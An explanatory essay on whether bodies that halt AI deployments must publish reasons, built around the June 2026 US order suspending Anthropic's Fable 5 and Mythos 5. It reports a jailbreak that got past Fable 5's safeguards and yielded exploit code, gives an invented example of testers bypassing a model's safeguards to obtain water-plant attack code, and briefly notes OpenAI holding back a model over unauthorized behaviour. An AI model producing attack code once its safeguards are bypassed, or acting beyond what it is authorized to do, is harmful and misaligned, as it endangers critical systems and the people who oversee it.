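# Should bodies that halt AI deployments be required to give public reasons?

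## What is a halt order, and what counts as giving public reasons for one?

Governments, courts and AI companies can stop an AI system that people already use. The users may get a full explanation, a single sentence, or nothing. Lawyers have long argued about when an official who closes a factory or pulls a drug from sale owes an explanation, and to whom. For AI, the question became practical in June 2026, when the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and did not publish its reasons.

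A halt order is a binding decision that stops or restricts the release, use or further deployment of an AI system. Its addressee is the company or person it binds. A provisional order rests on preliminary evidence and lapses on a set date unless another order replaces it. A final order follows a full finding on the evidence.

The word "binding" excludes much of what journalists call a halt. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to halt OpenAI's development of new models. This was a request, and only the court could turn it into an order. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the same month because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Companies often postpone products,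 but a postponement is a halt order only if some body inside the company can impose it on the rest, and Beaumont names no such body.

### Stopping a model that people already use

Most people who use a leading AI model never have a copy of it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on computers that the developer owns or rents. An app or an API (the channel through which other companies' software calls the model) sends each user's request to those computers and returns the answer. Whoever runs the computers can refuse requests, so a hosted model can be shut off within hours. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Shortly after midnight, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disabled both models.

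A complete switch-off is the bluntest of the options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted the measures open to a developer into five groups:

- restricting who can use the model, by blocking particular users or by keeping it open only to a list of named ones
- capping how much they use it, for instance with a limit on prompts per hour
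- removing features, such as the customer's ability to train the model further, or filtering what comes out
- forbidding certain uses, such as self-driving cars
- shutting the model down, which can mean withdrawing one version from the market, cutting the power, deleting the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it

A halt order can demand any of these, and the choice affects how much the body issuing it has to explain. If the order lets some users keep access to a model, the body has to explain why it excluded the others as well as what the danger is. A partial halt can also become a full one in practice. The June order barred only foreign nationals, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that Anthropic cut off every customer rather than try to sort them by nationality.

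Shutting down an AI model is quick, but it can do harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was pulled after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. When other companies have built a model into their products, a shutdown can break those products, and the paper warns that in some industries this could cost lives. A halt order therefore affects many people besides its recipient, and they will never see a letter that the government sends only to the recipient.

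Almost none of this works once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can then download the file, run it on their own machines and pass it on. A hosting site can take the file down, but NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that users who already have a copy can keep sharing it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither add safeguards to its open-weight gpt-oss models nor revoke access to them after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, says such models "cannot be recalled".

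For an open-weight model, an effective halt order has to come before publication, a point the blog essay *Responsibility follows control* also makes. A later order could still bind a hosting site or a company that uses the model, but not a stranger with a copy. Because hardly anyone outside the developer has used the model before publication, a regulator who blocks the release has to base its reasons mostly on tests and forecasts, whereas one who halts a hosted model can often point to something that happened.

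### Who can order a halt

Four kinds of body can currently halt an AI deployment. The first is ministries, such as the US Commerce Department, which used export controls for the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the department uses is-informed letters to tell individual companies privately that they need an export licence.

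Regulators can also halt AI deployments, including those whose remit is not AI. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order formally concerned data, but ChatGPT can hardly answer people in Italy without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked the service there. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

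Courts usually act because somebody sues. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) came in a case that the Dutch foundation Offlimits brought against the companies behind the chatbot Grok and the social network X. On 26 March 2026 the judge forbade Grok's maker to generate images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, or to produce child pornography there. The judge also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the chatbot broke the ban. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (also recorded in a second IRIS Merlin item). The order is hard to classify as provisional or final, because it came out of preliminary proceedings and rests on what the judge found plausible, yet has no end date.

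The last kind of body is part of the company itself, such as OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. OpenAI had earlier described a weaker power to delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. Neither description expressly mentions withdrawing a model that is already out.

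Very little is known about how the committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The models involved, the dates and the reasons are still not public.

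### The five parts of a statement of reasons

A statement of reasons is a written account of why a body made its order. A complete one has five parts. The Amsterdam judgment is a good example because it contains all five, though some are done better than others.

A statement of reasons begins with the rule that gives the body the legal power to make the order. The judge spent several paragraphs on this because two of the three defendants were American companies, and concluded that a Dutch court could hear the case under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and other European and Dutch rules on jurisdiction.

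In the findings of fact, the judge recorded an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. A test on 9 March 2026 mattered more to the outcome. In that test, Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing.

The standard applied is the test those facts have to meet. In this case, the GDPR forbids such images of real people without their consent, and the Dutch Civil Code's general duty of proper conduct forbids helping anyone make child pornography.

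The statement must then link the facts to the standard, a step that is easy to skip. The judge reasoned that because the video used a real person's face and Grok had not checked for consent, it was plausible that Grok still made the forbidden kind of image. The companies replied that they had fixed the problem, but the judge was unconvinced, partly because they had said it was impossible to generate child abuse material with Grok while also arguing that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.

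Lifting conditions, the fifth part, set out what must change for the order to end. The judgment gives little detail on these. X may offer Grok again once Grok stops breaking the ban, and the companies must confirm in writing how they have complied, but the judge set no test for whether they had. The Italian authority was far more specific, so users could work out roughly when ChatGPT might come back. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April 2023, gave OpenAI until 30 April to post a clear explanation of how ChatGPT uses personal data, ask users their age, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and change the legal basis it claimed for training on users' data. A plan for proper age checks was due by 31 May.

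An order at the other extreme contains almost none of this. Anthropic reported that the June letter cited "national security authorities" and gave no specific details of the concern. The table compares a bare order of that type with a full one. The full order and its statute, model and test results are invented.

| Part | Bare order | Full order (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | "National security authorities." | "Section 12 of the AI Safety Act allows the minister to suspend a hosted model for up to 30 days." |
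| Facts found | None | "On 3 March our laboratory got past the safeguards of Model Q in 41 of 50 attempts. The model then wrote working attack code for two controllers used in water plants. Three rival models, tested in the same way, did not." |
| Standard applied | None | "Section 12 requires substantial help with an attack on essential services: help that lets a person with ordinary computer training do what would otherwise take specialists." |
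| Link | None | "Our testers had no experience of water plants and had working code within four hours." |
| Lifting conditions | None | "This order ends on 4 April, or earlier if the same test succeeds in no more than 1 of 50 attempts." |

The full version takes about a hundred words and does not reveal how the testers got past the safeguards. The developer that receives it can dispute the 41 attempts or argue that four hours proves less than the minister thinks, whereas with the bare order it could dispute only the power to issue it. Rival developers not bound by the order can also check their own models against the standard it states. After the June order, Anthropic complained that applying the same treatment to everyone would stop essentially all new releases by the leading companies. The government had published no standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it meant to apply one to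 everyone.

### To whom, when and in how much detail

A demand that a halting body "explain itself" runs together three separate choices.

A body that halts a deployment can give its reasons to the addressee of the order, to a court that reviews the order, to a legislature that oversees the body, or to the public, and it can give each a different version. Public reasons are a statement that anyone can read. If only the addressee gets an explanation, the addressee also decides what everyone else hears. This happened to some extent in June. On the first evening, the public had Anthropic's account of the government's concern but none from the government.

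The timing of reasons also varies. A body can send its reasons before the order so that the recipient can respond, issue them with the order, supply them afterwards, or release them in stages. The Garante announced its ChatGPT order the day after making it. According to DataGuidance's *Italy*, a legal news item, the announcement cited the GDPR article that gave the authority its power and the five articles it believed OpenAI had breached. The detailed conditions for lifting the order followed twelve days later.

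The remaining choice is how much detail to give, and this varies greatly. The Amsterdam judgment runs to thirteen pages. OpenAI immediately gave a public explanation for holding back Astra, but it was very short. It said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Readers could tell that Astra had failed to meet a standard, but not what the standard was.

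Keeping these choices separate matters because many objections to public reasons apply to only one option within one choice. The worry that an explanation would teach attackers how to misuse a model is about detail, for example, while the objection that an emergency leaves no time to write is about timing. People with either objection could accept public reasons that came a week late and left out the method of misuse.

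### Reasons, hearings and evidence

Giving reasons also differs from holding a hearing, where the addressee can argue back, and from releasing the evidence, which lets others check the facts. In the Amsterdam case, the hearing took place on 12 March 2026 with members of the press present. The evidence was in the exhibits, which included screenshots of the video. The court gave its reasons in the judgment two weeks later.

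A body can provide one of these without the others. OpenAI had to obey the Italian order at once and had 20 days afterward to respond. Anthropic had some evidence but had to guess at the reasons. Officials described the suspected weakness to the company orally, and it reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed lay behind the order, but the government did not explain in its letter which facts had persuaded it.

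Disputes over evidence can look like disputes over reasons. Three days before the Amsterdam hearing, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for the account it had used, the exact prompts and the results, so that their clients could investigate. A judgment can be well reasoned without including these details, since a judge can describe a video without explaining how to recreate it, though in this case the judge did quote the prompt that produced the video. A regulator whose evidence consisted of instructions for making a weapon would presumably withhold them, but could still publish all five parts.

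## What happened when the United States halted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

The halt lasted eighteen days. The US government did not publish its order, so the public learned about it from Anthropic, reporters who obtained copies of the letters, and mostly anonymous officials.

### From release to return

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to let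 the public use a model this capable.

In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) traced the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that every leading company's models had worrying hacking abilities.

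On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but this did not persuade the officials. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. By 10 pm both models were offline for everyone.

Anthropic's senior technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It made no exception for Fable 5, so the version built for the public stayed off while a few organisations regained the one with fewer safeguards. The department withdrew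 all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the letter contained

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department has often sent these to American chip companies about particular customers in China, and Just Security notes that public restrictions often follow. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. Keeping it private makes some sense when it concerns one seller and one buyer, but less when it concerns a product with hundreds of millions of users.

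Reporters had copies of the letter within days, and it contained more than Anthropic's first statement had suggested. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

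Two news agencies described this letter in nearly opposite ways. Reuters reported that Lutnick had acted because officials feared that foreign military intelligence could use the models. Bloomberg, in a report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said that he "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but apparently gave no evidence for it, such as a test result or an incident. He also wrote little about when the restriction would be lifted. It would last "until further notice", and he explained how to apply for a licence but apparently not the criteria for granting one.

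It is doubtful that either power covers a model people use over the internet. Mayer Brown pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests many of its members thought the department lacked this power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

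Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers technology, which includes a model's weights. But the weights never leave Anthropic's computers when somebody uses the model, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as those that would help with a cyberattack. To justify barring every foreign user on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to stop such answers. On this view, the order's legality depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which the two sides disputed and the letter did not discuss.

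### What officials told reporters

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar" who still advised the administration, gave the fullest account from the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, but Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In a public post quoted by InfoQ (2026), he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem, after which the government would lift the order.

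Other officials focused more on Anthropic's conduct. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the order followed "begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. An official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

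People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. They said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

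People who were not on those calls cannot determine who was difficult. But the charge of recklessness differs from the reason in the letter, where the stated danger was foreign military intelligence. Neither of the powers that Lutnick cited makes a company's attitude a ground for action. Attitude could matter indirectly, since a weakness that a company refuses to fix remains a risk, but the government would have had to make that argument, and it apparently did not do so in the letter.

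Some evidence also suggests that the jailbreak was only the trigger. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, adds that officials had considered such controls a few weeks earlier, when they learned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They suspected the company of ties to China but held off after Anthropic cut its access. These earlier worries fit the military-intelligence ground much better than the jailbreak does. They would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though the public could not use it and nobody had claimed that its safeguards had failed.

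The table compares the three versions, using the five parts of a statement of reasons.

| Part | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Officials and advisers, to reporters or on X | Official public statements by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Emerging-technology controls and the military-intelligence rule | Little or nothing | None |
| Facts found | None reported | A trusted partner got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic would not fix the problem | None |
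| Standard applied | "Unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Unclear | None, apart from a mention of "diversion risks" on 30 June |
| Link | None reported | The jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon | None |
| Lifting conditions | A licence, on unstated criteria | Fix the jailbreak | None |

The middle column is the fullest, but it consists largely of social media posts and anonymous remarks. No official had signed it, and the government could drop or change any of it without having to explain why.

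### How serious was the jailbreak?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and that the weaknesses this jailbreak revealed in other people's software were minor and already known.

By 30 June Anthropic had tested this claim. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and many weaker ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a margin for error. It says the jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer requests within this margin, but not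 to produce the dangerous material the safeguards are meant to block.

This is decent evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but weaker evidence of what someone more determined might have got by the same method. It also comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Officials may have been thinking about what a more determined person could do. If so, their position was more reasonable than Anthropic's account suggests, but they published nothing that would let an outsider check.

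The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could have provided an independent view. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a government finds unacceptable. But the reported finding is awkward for the government, because shortcomings in the original safeguards supposedly made the order necessary.

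### Who asked for an explanation

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. The letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), comes close to a list of what a full statement of reasons would have contained:

- The members asked which legal powers the department had used, and whether it had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the statute attaches to emerging-technology controls.
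- They wanted the facts behind the military-intelligence finding, the technical tests, and the names of the agencies or contractors that took part in them.
- They asked whether other models could do the same things, including open-weight ones, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.
- Two questions dealt with fairness to Anthropic: when and how officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary fix, and whether they had given the company the facts and an opportunity to respond.
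- Four dealt with the way out. The members wanted the criteria for withdrawing the order, for restoring public access and for granting a licence, the timelines, and the name of whoever would decide.
- They asked whether other developers had received such letters or would receive them, and whether any general control would go through public rulemaking.

The members offered to meet in a classified session if necessary, but they wrote that companies and the public, as well as Congress, needed to know how the department distinguished one model from another. They set a deadline of 26 June, and the partial exemption came that day.

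About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had already written to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. Bracy reports that they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. They asked the government to lift the restrictions and commit to assessing AI risks openly and scientifically. The government had released none of its evidence, so they were presumably relying on Anthropic's account and their own experience with the models. They were probably more confident that there was no "real risk" than they had grounds to be.

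Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada, whom the order would have barred even if Anthropic had kept its American users online. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The case would have been hard to win, since the same Act exempts export decisions from most ordinary court review.

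The court never decided the question because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion would not have learned the reasons for the halt from a private letter to Anthropic, however detailed.

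Politicians in allied countries mostly complained about losing access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been trying out the model and researchers had been studying it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access partway through its evaluation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the halt, a presidential memorandum had required US agencies to make sure that no company could disable AI systems their staff depend on.

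Public reasons would have helped these governments a little, by letting them check whether the danger applied to their own systems and guess how long the halt would last. But they objected mainly to Washington's power to switch the model off at all, and even a well-argued order would not have changed that.

### What the government said later

Lutnick announced the end of the controls in posts on X, where he mentioned an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and two weeks of work with Anthropic. It was not clear which changes or assurances had satisfied the officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

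The terms were in another private letter, which Reuters saw. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that it hardly limits the department.

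Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff for joint research, and computing power. It also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily somebody could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to find. Anthropic said governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. If that is right, the department had no recognised standard to state on 12 June, although it could still have stated its own.

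In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, at a hearing about the bureau's budget. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done this evaluation, Kessler said that such work belonged elsewhere in the department, and cited CAISI.

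These are after-the-fact reasons, which a body first gives once somebody has challenged its decision, but they may still be true. An evaluation would support Kessler if it was dated before 5:21 pm on 12 June, but not if it was written during the negotiations. Officials had about a day between Jassy's warning and the letter, which is little time for a new technical assessment, though the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release.

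Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This answered only part of what the four House members had asked. They had also asked about the separate consultation and notice process for emerging technologies, which was the other legal ground in the letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

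### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

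OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, so it was not a halt order. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline, and PYMNTS described the request as pressure. Kessler made the connection explicit a few weeks later, telling the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A rule that required public reasons only for binding orders would not have covered the GPT-5.6 request, and it would give officials a motive to make requests instead of issuing orders.

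The cooperation Kessler had in mind comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licensing system, but ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

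The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, so it does not apply to the Chinese models the security experts had mentioned. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and the Center for American Progress called on Congress to hold hearings.

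This secrecy goes further than in June, because an unpublished framework hides the standard for every decision, not just the reasons for one. Even a developer that wants to comply has to ask officials privately what they expect. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, had already called the system for approving models "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other without anyone outside knowing.

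### Why did the government reverse the order?

The June halt is weak evidence that an order without reasons cannot last, because several things other than the lack of reasons could have ended that order just as quickly.

Anthropic's concessions are the best supported explanation for why the government lifted the control. Sacks had said from the first weekend that the government would do so once the company fixed the problem. The company built a new filter, and Lutnick's final letter tied the withdrawal to its commitments. But if the government had backed down for some other reason, it would still have preferred to announce that the company had given way. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible. They settled for a filter that reliably stops one technique.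 Either their original demand was softer than the press reported or they also made substantial concessions, and it is hard to tell which because the government did not publish its conditions for lifting the control.

The government's weak legal position may also have mattered. The partial exemption came three days after Legion sued, and the full withdrawal a week after. By withdrawing the order, the government avoided defending a new and doubtful use of export law in court. But the timing is little evidence that the suit influenced the decision, because Legion had only said it would ask for an emergency ruling, and the talks with Anthropic had started well before the suit.

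Customers' losses and allies' alarm also put pressure on the government to end the halt. Three days in, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This pressure would have existed even if Lutnick had published a flawless statement of reasons on the first evening.

The government clearly lost some support by not explaining the order, including from two Republicans in the House. Its silence may also have made the other pressures worse. But it lifted the order without ever explaining it, so the demand for reasons did not force it to give any. The GPT-5.6 restriction also ended quickly, after twelve days, though OpenAI had agreed to it and there was no order to challenge. This suggests the administration was generally willing to lift restrictions once it felt it had some control over a model's release,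 but two cases are far too few to be confident.

The effect of the silence on suspicions about motive is easier to trace. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Within days, Just Security pointed out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, how to remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. The department could have run the same tests on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and published the scores without revealing the technique. If Fable 5 had done clearly worse, the charge of favouritism would have been much weaker. If the scores had been about equal, the department would have had to explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

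## Why might a body that halts an AI system owe the public its reasons?

A government that loses support by keeping quiet has not necessarily done anything wrong, so showing that it owes an explanation takes a further argument. Lawyers and philosophers have offered at least five. They disagree about what is wrong with an unexplained order, and therefore about who must receive the explanation. Most were writing about judges or ordinary regulators, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to an AI halt.

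### Catching errors before they bind

People who decide quickly make mistakes that they would notice if they had to write down their reasons. A mistaken halt does damage that the body cannot fully repair by lifting the halt later. If both premises hold, a body should write down its reasons before its order takes effect, even if nobody else ever reads them.

Mendes, in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, traces this idea in European law to a 1963 dispute over tariff quotas. Advocate General Roemer, who advised the European Court of Justice on the case, wrote that the obligation to give reasons forces officials to "give careful consideration to the conditions giving rise to the decision". Judges similarly say that an opinion "will not write" when a conclusion looked right until somebody tried to defend it on paper.

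If the Commerce Department had needed to write a full statement of its reasons on 12 June, officials would have had to explain how a jailbreak of Fable 5 made foreign military intelligence more likely to obtain the models, and why the order should also cover Mythos 5 when nobody had said its safeguards had failed. They may have had good answers, perhaps even in an internal memo. If they had none, they would have found this out while drafting the statement, before the two models went offline.

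However, people often decide first and justify later. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) describes the view of the Legal Realists, an American school of legal thought, that judges tend to see the preferred outcome in a flash and then look for rules that support it. Schauer says the conventional wisdom is almost certainly that judicial opinions make discretionary choices look as if earlier cases had compelled them. If officials work the same way, requiring them to write reasons will produce after-the-fact justifications without changing their decisions.

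An official rationalising a decision to halt a model can leave out awkward facts but still needs some that support the decision, and sometimes there are none. So a duty to give written reasons should screen out orders that no facts support. It will do much less to stop an order with a plausible case and a bad motive.

How much writing down reasons helps is an empirical question. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that researchers had studied whether giving reasons makes judges less prone to cognitive biases, but not whether it makes them less likely to depart from formal legal rules. Officials working to a deadline of an hour or two are also in a very different position from judges, so research on judges may not apply to them.

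### Respect for the people who bear the burden

The next argument would apply even if writing reasons never improved a single decision. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A halt order takes something away from people by force of law.
2. Those people are capable of judging for themselves whether the order makes sense.
3. A government that burdens such people without telling them why is treating them as objects to move around.
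4. So it owes them its reasons.

*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) gives the best-known version of the argument that officials owe reasons to the people they coerce. Mashaw starts from the philosopher John Gardner's observation that rational beings want to have had adequate reasons for what they did. He then argues that coercing people without reasons denies "our moral agency and our political standing as citizens". On this view, a body that halts an AI system owes its reasons even when the order is correct and no court will review it.

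Mashaw also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall in answer to the worry that explaining everything would be too much work: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". Marshall wrote this in a 1972 case about an untenured college teacher who had lost his job without explanation. It has never been the law, because he was dissenting.

A sceptic can accept all four steps and still conclude that the Commerce Department owed a better explanation only to Anthropic, because Anthropic received the order. The users merely lost a product, which happens all the time. When a company retires an old model, nobody thinks it has denied its customers' moral agency.

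American law draws roughly the same line. Mashaw explains that people harmed indirectly by an order aimed at someone else generally get neither a hearing nor reasons. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), which he cites, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop paying for care at a nursing home without first giving the residents a hearing, even though they might have to move.

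Mashaw thinks this is the wrong place to draw the line, and the June halt is a good example of why. A company that retires a model is making its own choice, but a government that halts one interferes with both the company and its customers by stopping a willing seller from serving willing buyers. The Canadian developers at Legion, the legal software company that sued, also belonged to the group that the government wanted to exclude, so they have a stronger claim to reasons than Legion's American staff.

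The size of the loss matters too. A company that has built its product on a model has far more at stake than somebody who used it to plan meals and could switch to a competitor the same evening, so the government seems to wrong the company more by staying silent. Still, small burdens on a few hundred million people add up to a large one, and writing a short explanation takes the same effort however many people read it.

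European law goes a little further than American law here. According to Mendes, when the EU's courts decide how full a statement of reasons must be, they consider the interests of the addressee and of other people "directly and individually concerned". That might help a company in Legion's position, but probably not an ordinary subscriber, who is in the same position as millions of others.

### Holding the body to account

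Most officials who can halt an AI system are not elected. Courts, legislators and voters are supposed to correct them if they misuse that power, but cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The officials should therefore disclose their reasons.

Mashaw adds that legislators cannot watch every agency, but they can make agencies explain themselves to people with a stake in the outcome, who will complain if something looks wrong. In June, Legion and the security experts who wrote to Lutnick could have checked a statement and raised any problems, but they had none to check.

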